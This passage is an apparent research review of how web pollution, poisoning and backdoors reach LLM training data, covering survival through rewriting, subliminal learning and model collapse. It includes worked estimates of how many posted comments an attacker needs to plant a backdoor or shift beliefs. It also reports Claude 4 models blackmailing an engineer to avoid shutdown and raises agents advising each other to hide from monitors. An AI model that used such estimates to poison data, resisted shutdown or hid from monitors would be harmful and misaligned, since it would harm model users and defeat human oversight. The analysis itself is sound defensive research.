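Models are sensitive to their training text, which makes pollution a risk but also lets developers counter it by adding good text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI worked even with all the negative web text left in, and it worked much better than removing text about AI. A developer might therefore not need to find every bad page.

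*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's commercial models. Some Claude 4 models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

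They then trained models further on generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller test, 14 million tokens of stories, less than a millionth of the amount in MAI-Base-1's pretraining run, were enough to reduce misaligned behaviour significantly. The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless.

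The content of the good text made a large difference. Examples of an assistant simply declining to misbehave, in situations much like the test, cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the assistant explained its values cut it to about 3%. So a developer can't counter pollution just by adding an equal volume of pleasant text.

Researchers have shown this defence to work only on general tendencies, and against the mix of stories already on the web. Kutasov and colleagues didn't plant any bad documents to see whether good ones would cancel them out. To correct a false belief, a developer would need accurate text about that subject, so it would need some idea of which beliefs were under attack. To counter a backdoor, it would need to know the trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that its good documents failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which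 a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely.

### A worked example

The results on count can be combined with the inclusion probability to estimate how much effort an attack would take. The number of polluted documents a model sees is roughly:

documents seen = pages targeted × inclusion probability × epochs

Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability for comments at about 0.13% per crawled page. To get 250 comments into a corpus that the model trains on once, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,500 times.

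MAI-Base-1 trained on 0.55 epochs of its general web text, which raises the amount an attacker would need to about 350,000 pages, or 12,000 comments. If Microsoft halved its use of web text again, the attacker would need about 700,000 pages, or 24,000 comments. That increase would take little extra effort for someone using automated software.

The next table holds the attack fixed at 190,000 pages and assumes comments of 50 tokens. The first three developers train on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did, and the last adds another 30 trillion tokens of clean material from other sources:

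| Use of 8.1 trillion available web tokens | Total training tokens | Web share | Polluted comments seen | Polluted tokens per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 30 trillion | 27% | 250 | 417 |
| 0.55 epochs | 30 trillion | 15% | 138 | 229 |
| 0.275 epochs | 30 trillion | 7.4% | 69 | 115 |
| 0.55 epochs | 60 trillion | 7.4% | 138 | 115 |

The last two developers train on the same share of polluted text, but the developer that added clean material instead of cutting web text trains its model on twice as many polluted comments.

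This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because it combines measurements from different pipelines. The inclusion probability comes from Olmo 3's filters, the number of epochs from Microsoft, and the threshold of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues. Their poisoned documents were also much longer than a comment and consisted largely of gibberish, which a quality filter might catch. If the number of poisoned tokens matters rather than the number of documents, matching their dose would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus, and the attacker would have to post nearly 400,000 to get that many included.

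Other kinds of attack need far more documents. The command-running backdoor reached its high success rate with about 500,000. To get that many comments into Microsoft's mixture, an attacker would have to post about 23 million, a number equal to nearly a third of the 74 million pages with comments in a monthly crawl.

The estimate of how much polluted text it takes to change a model's beliefs depends almost entirely on whether the number of polluted tokens matters or their share of the training data. The smallest amount of polluted text Graf and colleagues gave their 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, or 0.001% of its training data. An attacker could deliver the same number of tokens to a model like MAI-Base-1 by posting about 480,000 comments, which would be a large spam campaign. Delivering the same share would take about 280 million comments, almost four for every page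 with comments in the crawl, which is close to impossible.

No published experiment shows which figure is more accurate at this scale. The largest corpus in which Souly and colleagues tested their 250 documents had 260 billion tokens. MAI-Base-1's corpus is about 115 times larger, a bigger jump than the whole range of corpus sizes over which they showed that the count stays constant.

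## Whether synthetic and licensed data can replace crawled text

To train a model on fewer polluted documents, a developer has to leave out web pages and replace them with other data. The candidates are synthetic data, licensed text and web pages stored before chatbots became common. Researchers have compared many such mixtures, though mostly with models far smaller than the leading ones.

### The early all-synthetic models

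Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, almost entirely without web pages (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). The team had existing language models write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style prose on 20,000 topics, then added 7 billion tokens from an earlier model's training data, mostly real code. The team still used web text in a small way, putting samples of it in the prompts to make the output more varied.

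Phi-1.5 did better on reasoning than Llama 2 7B, a model about five times its size. It solved 40.2% of a set of school mathematics problems by writing short programs, while Llama 2 7B solved 14.6%. A version of Phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text and code solved fewer than 3%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, Phi-1.5 scored lower than Llama 2 7B, with 37.6% against 45.3%.

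Leaving out web text also seemed to make the model safer. On 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text, Phi-1.5 failed 34 and Llama 2 7B failed 54. The team also asked several models to continue a sentence about what a newly self-aware AI would do first. Falcon-7B, which had trained on web text, wrote about killing people, while Phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand the motives behind human instructions. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the evidence from *Alignment Pretraining* that web stories about AI shape how a model expects an AI to behave.

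Yet the same team got better results in mathematics and coding when it put web text back. A variant whose training data was about 40% filtered web text solved 44.6% of the mathematics problems and 41.4% of a set of Python exercises, while the original solved 34.1% of the Python exercises. The variant also trained on twice as many tokens, so the web text may not account for all of the improvement.

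Hugging Face publicly reproduced the Phi approach in 2024 with a model called Cosmo-1B. Its training data, Cosmopedia, consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that another model wrote from prompts based on web pages. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from Pleias, explains that relying on a single textbook template put both projects at risk of losing variety, and that later Phi models used selected web text again.

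Benchmarks can miss some of the abilities that a model trained on generated textbooks lacks. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), an NVIDIA researcher points out that nobody can list everything a model should know, and that these models lack abilities users expect but never ask for. A developer can't write a textbook chapter or a test for an ability it hasn't thought of, though the web covers many such abilities by accident.

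Phi-4 shows the same trade-off in a larger model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text to train it, and also used selected web pages and licensed books (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Phi-4 scored 80.4% on competition mathematics, up from 44.6% for the previous Phi model, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 7.6% to 3.0%. Post-training may explain part of that fall, since a model that learns to decline when unsure gives fewer correct answers. But even before post-training, Phi-4 was slightly worse than its predecessor at trivia and better on the other seven tests reported.

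### Newer methods still start from existing documents

Most developers have since moved from inventing textbooks to rewriting documents they already have. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, describes a method that rewrites good web pages in many different styles. The company tested the method on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 14 standard benchmarks. In its comparisons of synthetic datasets, 60% of the training tokens were ordinary web text and 40% were synthetic:

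| Parameters | Web text only | With NVIDIA's rewritten web text | With BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.7% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 53.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | 56.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The gain of about seven points over web text alone exaggerates the benefit of rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote pages it had selected for quality, while the web-only models were trained on a lightly filtered dataset. The comparison with NVIDIA's data, which also came from good pages, is fairer and shows a gain of two to three points. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it has an interest in the result.

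The company also simulated a shortage of web text. A small model scored 46.2% after training on 20 billion tokens of good web text, 45.5% after training on only 10 billion tokens repeated twice, and 50.4% after training on a half-and-half mixture of real text and BeyondWeb's rewritten text. So, at this size, well-made synthetic text can help a model more than the same amount of additional web text. However, the rewriting model had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added some of its own knowledge.

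*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using no outside model. The method finds pairs of related documents in a web corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. It then runs that model across the corpus to produce new documents, and trains on the real and generated text together.

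The team compared training on generated documents with repeating a limited corpus 20 times, and with training on 10 to 20 times as much distinct real text. The models had 3 or 6 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens. Across three settings, the generated documents produced 42% to 58% of the improvement that the extra real text did. In the largest run, accuracy rose by 1.3 points with generated documents and by 2.3 with the extra real text.

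Both methods still depend on the web. BeyondWeb rewrites web pages, and Yang and colleagues train their generator on web documents and then prompt it with them. But these methods let a developer choose its sources more carefully. In one *BeyondWeb* test, rewriting high-quality pages gave slightly better results than rewriting low-quality ones (49.2% against 48.6%), even though the model had already trained on the original high-quality pages. A developer could therefore rewrite only pages from sites it trusts without losing much performance, at least in a small model.

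### The best share of synthetic text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of mixtures and reports on more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers mixed Common Crawl text with rewritten web pages or generated textbooks and measured how well each model predicted other text. When the training budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds crawled text matched models trained on crawled text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the data. Rewritten pages alone were no better than crawled text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse.

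*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a stricter comparison. At three model sizes, models trained only on good rewritten text did worse than those trained on the best raw web text, and a mixture of the two beat web text alone. Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered crawl, which probably explains why rewritten text could match it in their experiments.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) looks at the best share for documents generated by Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining:

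| Source | Type of synthetic text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rewritten web pages | About 30%, with 67% nearly as good |
| Kang and colleagues | Generated textbooks | 33% clearly better than 67% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents based on related ones | About 12.5% at 3 billion parameters, 25% at 6 billion |

The two studies seem to conflict on larger models. Kang and colleagues predict that larger models will tolerate less synthetic text, while in the other study, the best share of synthetic text doubled when the model doubled in size. The difference may come from what the synthetic text replaced. Kang and colleagues had plenty of fresh web text, but the other experiments had so little that the alternative was to repeat the same pages many times. The best share for the 6-billion-parameter model, 25%, was also the highest tested, so the true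 optimum could be higher.

These results suggest that developers could reduce the share of raw web text somewhat further. If a developer with Microsoft's mixture replaced two thirds of its 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text with rewritten pages, 1.5 trillion tokens of raw web text would remain, or 5% of the total. The other 3 trillion tokens would still derive from the web, so the reduction in exposure to pollution would depend on which pages the developer rewrote and how much pollution survived the rewriting.

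### What happens to rare facts

Rewriting a page tends to preserve its main points and lose its details. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured this on Wikipedia articles. Two common rewriting methods kept 82% and 84% of the facts in articles with fewer than 20 facts, but only 61% and 67% in articles with at least 100. The rewritten versions often left out minor people and organisations or individual table rows, and they reduced exact dates to years.

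To remedy this, the team first extracted each fact and then had a model write about it in several forms. This raised coverage in the densest articles to 83%. After extra training on the resulting text, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 37.2% of the questions in a test that includes many obscure subjects, up from 29.2%. With the better of the two common methods, it answered 33.0%. Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss, but those that discard the originals will still lose some facts.

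Synthetic text also can't supply facts that its sources lack. In the largest experiment by Yang and colleagues, generated documents raised the score on a trivia test by 0.5 points, while additional real text raised it by 3.2. On another set of factual questions, generated documents added 3.8 points and real text added 5.2, so the gap depends on which facts are tested.

*It's All Training* shows what a model knows when all its training text is synthetic. Pleias generated nearly 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and a smaller set of other documents. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this data scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs. But it did much worse than a similar-sized commercial model on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

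The team then asked its largest model about subjects from the chosen articles and about 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. The model declined to answer 20% of the questions about the chosen subjects and 67% of those about the others. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims about the chosen subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the others. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% of the questions about the other subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. An all-synthetic model can thus learn to decline many questions about subjects outside its training data, but its developer has to choose in advance which subjects that data covers.

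People could plausibly check a collection of 58,000 articles for pollution, but not billions of web pages. However, an error in one of those articles could matter far more than one on an average web page, because the Pleias method generates text about each passage roughly 100 times.

### Variety matters more in larger models

Microsoft AI found a reason to be careful about applying results from small experiments to frontier models. While developing an earlier generation of its models, it compared a training mixture that was about half code with one that contained much more STEM text. The models had either 5 or 23 billion active parameters (the parameters used for any one token), and Microsoft tested them on STEM material it had kept out of training.

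The STEM-heavy mixture did better in a model with 5 billion active parameters. In a model with 23 billion, it led early in a run of about 20 trillion tokens, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it around the middle and finished ahead. Microsoft suspects the cause was two STEM sources that were high in quality but had little variety and many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. A small model may benefit from such material throughout training, while a larger one may run out of things to learn from it.

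That explanation is a hypothesis, because Microsoft doesn't report a run that changed only those two sources. If it is right, a narrow substitute for web text could do very well in a small experiment but worse than expected in a large model. Synthetic data is especially likely to be narrow because models tend to repeat the same phrasing and formats. *BeyondWeb* likewise found that using several rewriting methods became important as training grew to a trillion tokens. Its gains held up at 8 billion parameters, but that is well short of the size at which Microsoft's ranking reversed.

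The winning mixture in the experiment was heavy in code, so the result doesn't show that variety has to come from general web pages. In other Microsoft tests, models did better on graduate-level physics when they trained on more PDFs or more STEM and math pages from the web, while adding general web text made little difference. So a developer that mainly wants a model to be good at science and programming can probably cut general web text further. But general knowledge counted for only 10% of the measure Microsoft used to choose its final mixture, and a developer that cared more about general knowledge would probably keep more web text.

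### How much licensed text there is

Books and journals supply 0.6 trillion of the 29.2 trillion unique tokens in Microsoft's corpus, or about 2%. Microsoft also buys other datasets of undisclosed size, so the licensed total may be higher. The company allows at most eight passes through any dataset, to prevent the model from memorizing it. Eight passes through the books and journals would give 4.8 trillion tokens, slightly more than the general web text in the mixture, so in volume alone they could replace that text.

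Repeating the text too often would make a model worse. Yang and colleagues cite research in which up to four passes did almost no harm, but Tramel reports that large models of the kind Microsoft builds begin to get worse after about two. Two passes through the books and journals would supply 1.2 trillion tokens, only about 0.3 trillion more than Microsoft already uses. Books also contain little of the kind of writing found on forums, in product manuals or on local news sites.

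Tramel roughly estimates that news, book and academic publishers could license another 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, and that forums like Reddit could license 1 to 2 trillion. Most of the text available to license may therefore come from sites where anyone can open an account.

A licence to use a text doesn't establish who wrote it. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. In April 2025, the moderators of its debating forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. The moderators had learned of the experiment from the researchers. It isn't publicly known whether any of the comments reached a training set, but the case shows that machine-written posts can appear in the kind of conversation that makes a forum worth licensing.

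Text from publishers is probably cleaner, since an editor has usually reviewed it. But it may not all be human-written, because authors use chatbots too. Microsoft's account of how it processes books and journals covers scanning errors, duplicates and quality, but doesn't mention the AI-text detector that the company runs on web pages. The newest books and journals Microsoft uses date from March 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

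### Freezing the web before ChatGPT

A developer could instead limit its web text to pages stored before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and add newer text from sources it has checked. The old pages contain hardly any chatbot text, and agents posting today can't alter the stored copies. However, the pages would still include human propaganda, spam and stories about hostile AI.

The supply of old pages is probably large enough, at least for a mixture like Microsoft's. After filtering, Microsoft had about 4.6 billion general English pages from its own crawler, which started in 2024, and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl. Without its own crawl, it would have about 3.1 trillion of its 8.1 trillion tokens of web text left, assuming pages from the two sources are similar in length. It would have to train on those about one and a half times to reach the 4.5 trillion tokens it uses now. Some of the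 Common Crawl pages are also too recent, because Microsoft keeps the latest copy of each page. If half of them had to be removed, it would have to train on the rest about three times. Using older copies of the same pages could replace some of the lost text.

The greater cost is in current knowledge. Microsoft's data ends at different dates depending on the source:

| Source | Latest data |
|---|---|
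| Public code | June 2025 |
| Web pages | September 2025 |
| PDFs from the web | December 2025 |
| Books and journals | March 2026 |

Freezing MAI-Thinking-1's web pages in November 2022 would have removed 34 months of pages. Its newest pages were about nine months old when it came out in June 2026, but with the freeze they would have been about three and a half years old. Each later model trained on the frozen pages would be further out of date. Freezing public code as well would protect against agents that publish on GitHub, but the model would not see new programming libraries or changes to old ones.

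Checked sources could fill part of the gap. Microsoft's books and journals are already more recent than its web pages, and licensed news could cover major events. Pleias also found that a model can learn a specialised subject from a fairly small collection. It generated training text from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles, and its model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. A developer might update a frozen corpus similarly, one subject at a time. The corpus would still miss recent facts that appear only on small websites, such as a forum user's fix for a new software bug.

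There seems to be no published experiment comparing otherwise identical models trained on frozen and current web text, so the overall loss in ability from using frozen text is unknown. Microsoft takes a milder approach, using its detector and manual inspection to find and remove domains with a lot of AI-generated text. This keeps the corpus current, but it would probably not remove a mostly human-written site where agents had added a few pages, like the German programming wiki.

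How well a frozen corpus protects a model also depends on how well the developer checks any text it adds. Suppose the developer adds 50 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a 30-trillion-token training run. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 50 million documents, too many for people to read. If just one in 200,000 were poisoned, the model would be trained on 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to create a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

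## Whether pollution passes through synthetic data

The reassuring argument's third premise is that the data replacing web text is clean. Most synthetic data comes from models trained on the web, and much of it starts from web pages, so it could carry the web's pollution. A model may copy pollution from a page it rewrites, or repeat pollution it absorbed in training when answering ordinary prompts. A model's traits may also pass to another model through text that seems unrelated to them.

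### Rewriting a polluted page

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had tried in pretraining. They inserted each kind of poison into about 260 to 310 web documents that had already passed Olmo 3's filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what remained:

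| Inserted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) says rewriting is supposed to "preserve information while optimizing the presentation". The model drops random characters as noise, but it usually keeps a planted claim, such as that Pfizer's vaccine has milder side effects than Moderna's, because the claim looks like information. In tests by Wang and colleagues, common rewriting methods kept 61% to 84% of the facts in Wikipedia articles. A planted claim therefore survives rewriting about as often as a genuine fact.

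These rates show how much a developer would gain by replacing raw web pages with rewritten ones. Suppose a developer with Microsoft's mixture replaces 3 trillion of its 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text with rewritten pages, rewriting each page once at about the same length. Its exposure, compared with before, would be:

(1.5 + 3 × survival rate) / 4.5

False claims have a survival rate of 0.653, so exposure to them falls only to 77% of its original level, even though the raw web's share of the mixture falls by two thirds. In Graf and colleagues' two largest base models, even a hundredfold cut in the poison removed less than half of the shift in beliefs, so a reduction this small would probably make little difference to a large model.

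Rewriting can even increase a model's exposure to a false claim. If a developer rewrites a polluted page in four styles, about 2.6 of the rewrites will contain the false claim on average, compared with one original page. The rewrites will also word the claim differently, and *Believe It or Not* found that variety makes a model more likely to believe an implausible claim. Developers may have little incentive to avoid dubious pages, because *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that the quality of the source pages hardly affects a model's performance when the rest of the mixture is good.

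Simple backdoors survive much less often. About 21,000 documents with a trigger and random characters would have to be rewritten for 250 to survive (250 ÷ 0.012). That 83-fold increase is far more protection than the 5.5-fold fall in the web's share between GPT-3 and MAI-Base-1 could offer. But rewriting doesn't remove poison from any raw pages that the developer keeps. Graf and colleagues also didn't test backdoors written as ordinary prose, the kind that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A rewriting model might preserve those as readily as any other technical note.

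They also did not test text written by autonomous agents. If an agent's post advises other agents on how to hide from human monitors, the harm comes from the post's meaning rather than its exact words. The 70% survival rate for harmful answers suggests that such advice would often get through.

### Ordinary prompts to a polluted model

Some synthetic data starts from questions or instructions rather than documents. A developer gives a large set of them to one model and trains another on the answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether a poisoned model passes on its poison this way. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples created backdoors. The others were meant to change what the model said about a subject, such as by making it praise Donald Trump or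 give the wrong value for the mathematical constant e.

Most of the attacks worked on the first model, which responded to the trigger at least 84% of the time in 13 of 15 backdoor tests. But when Liang and colleagues gave the poisoned models ordinary prompts, almost none of the poison appeared in the answers. They report that less than 0.1% of the generated text was polluted, though their detailed results range from 0 to 1.1%, with all but one below 0.5%. Even the highest figure is below the 2% in the original training data.

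They attribute this to how rarely the prompts touched on the poisoned subject. In the prompt collections they examined, between 0.00% and 0.24% of prompts did. The polluted share of the generated text is roughly:

share of prompts on the subject × share of those answers that are polluted

If 0.24% of prompts concern the subject and the model gives a polluted answer every time, only 0.24% of the generated text is polluted. Adding more poison to the first model's training data can't raise that figure, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. Backdoors are similarly limited. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the next model can't learn from the answers what the trigger does. Liang and colleagues also designed poison to spread through synthetic data, and it often appeared in more than half of the generated text.

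A small share can still be a large number of documents. Microsoft's Phi-4 team generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text. If 0.1% of that were polluted, it would amount to 400,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the evidence on false beliefs suggests that the quantity of polluted text matters more than its share. An obscure subject would come up less often, but a developer that wants broad coverage may deliberately request text about thousands of subjects. If it requests articles on every car manufacturer, a model wrongly biased toward Citroën could show that bias in its articles, which could make up much of the next model's training text about Citroën.

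The experiment also tested only poison tied to a subject or a trigger, but a general fault, such as careless arithmetic or a readiness to deceive, could appear in answers to almost any prompt. The low rates that Liang and colleagues found are therefore good evidence about ordinary backdoors, weaker evidence about false beliefs, and no evidence about changes in how a model tends to act.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

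In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which screening synthetic text would miss. A "teacher" model with some trait writes text that doesn't mention the trait, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal. The researchers then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%.

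Text other than numbers can also pass on traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similar effects with Python code and worked mathematics problems, two common kinds of synthetic data, and finds that preferences for related things often shift as well. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have used the same method to pass on backdoors. So a backdoor that rarely appears in a model's answers to ordinary prompts might still affect a closely related student.

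Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student and teacher having the same starting point. A simplified version of the argument uses a little calculus. Suppose both models begin with parameters θ, and the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change Δ. On an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters by:

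δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the one that gave the teacher its trait is:

Δ · δ = η |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever x is about. Imitating the teacher's random numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's parameters, including those responsible for its preference for wolves. If the student had started from different parameters, its J(x) would differ too, and the overlap could be negative.

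Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters. They used small models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, for which they could vary the random starting weights and the order of the training data separately. For each pairing they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, meaning those trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

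| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

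A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Even with different starting weights and data order, one student's preference rose by 61 points. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction between larger models from the Qwen and OLMo families. Preferences may pass between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, because prose can carry more meaning. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened through filtered prose.

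Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all parameters, though they showed this only in a very small model. Nearly all these experiments tested harmless preferences, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to large models or dangerous traits.

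### How often teacher and student share a base model

When one developer trains both teacher and student, the two often share a base model during post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding from a base model, then combining their abilities in a single student. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes four specialist teachers that all start from one checkpoint, and in *SAIL* (2026), the specialists and the student start from the same checkpoint. Microsoft uses checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 to write post-training data for a model built on MAI-Base-1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts an older case, in which the developer of DeepSeek-R1 used text written by an earlier model, R1-Zero, and later restarted training from the base model behind both.

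Pretraining is different because a new base model normally starts from fresh random weights, so it doesn't share a starting point with the older models that wrote its synthetic data. That puts it in the weaker rows of the table. OpenAI used text from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 to train GPT-6 Astra, but it hasn't said whether any of these models share a base.

This limits how much subliminal learning adds to the threat from the web. If pollution gets into a base model during pretraining, every model built on that base already has it, whether or not it trains on a teacher's text. Subliminal learning matters more when a teacher acquires a fault later, for instance from polluted examples in its own specialist training. The student could then acquire the fault even if the developer had removed every visible sign of it from the teacher's text.

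Some newer training methods may weaken the protection that a different base model gives. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4's developer uses to combine the model's experts, the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies its probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities contain far more information than finished text. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and that students sharing the teacher's base did not consistently pick them up more strongly. The effect shrank sharply when they removed the animals' names from the probabilities, so much of the signal was less hidden than in the number experiments.

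One model can also influence another without supplying any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge scored a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the judge's traits passed to the student through the scores alone.

### How rare knowledge disappears

Models can deteriorate by training on one another's output, even if no one has poisoned the data. Researchers call this model collapse, and models lose rare material first.

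Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes two about a rare disease. A model learns the exact proportions and writes 1,000 new documents, choosing each subject at random in those proportions. The chance that none of them is about the disease is:

(1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.135, or about 14%

If that happens, the next model and its successors have no documents about the disease to learn from. If some documents about the disease remain, their number may have changed to one or three, and the next generation draws again from the new proportion. The chance that the disease has vanished from the data is about 54% by the fifth generation and about 71% by the tenth. A subject with 100 documents has almost no chance of vanishing at the first step.

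The models in this example make no mistakes, so the loss comes entirely from sampling. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two further sources of error: models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

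To show the effect in a language model, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned a new copy on the result, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. The paper became well known for warning about training on a web full of machine-written text, but it also contained evidence that a modest amount of human text helps a great deal.

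### Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data each time a new model comes out. They trained a series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the error on test stories grew with every generation. When the output was added to everything collected before, the error stayed the same or fell. Models still got worse when the team replaced the old data with purely synthetic stories in a set as large as the accumulated one, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

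Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the error that the first round of training adds, replacing the data each time adds the same amount again, so the error after n rounds is n × E. When data accumulates, the newest batch is only about 1/n of the total at round n, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of that fraction:

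E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) < 1.65 × E

The error therefore never exceeds a fixed limit, however many generations follow. In the language experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was synthetic too. The result shows that keeping the original data preserves whatever was in it, including any faults.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing from theory that mixing in real data doesn't fully fix the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether a model does worse than one trained on the same amount of purely real data. Models could remain worse than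 those trained on real data without their error continuing to grow. *Position* (2025) traces much of the debate to such differences, including whether researchers assume that new data replaces the old.

The most recent results put numbers on how much human text helps. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how many of the rarer words in the first generation's text still appeared after repeated copying. One series used a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used OPT-125m and Wikipedia articles:

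| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words left, simple model (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |
| All earlier data kept | 100% | Not reported |

Random sampling, as in the disease example, predicted the simple model's word losses almost exactly. But when OPT-125m trained only on its own output, it kept more words than sampling alone would allow. Le suggests this is because each generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, which already contained the missing words.

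Le's results also suggest that developers could speed up the loss of unusual knowledge by filtering synthetic text for quality. With purely synthetic data, keeping a random half of the simple model's output left 20% of the rare words, as before. Keeping the half that looked most like human reference text left only 2%, because rare words look unusual.

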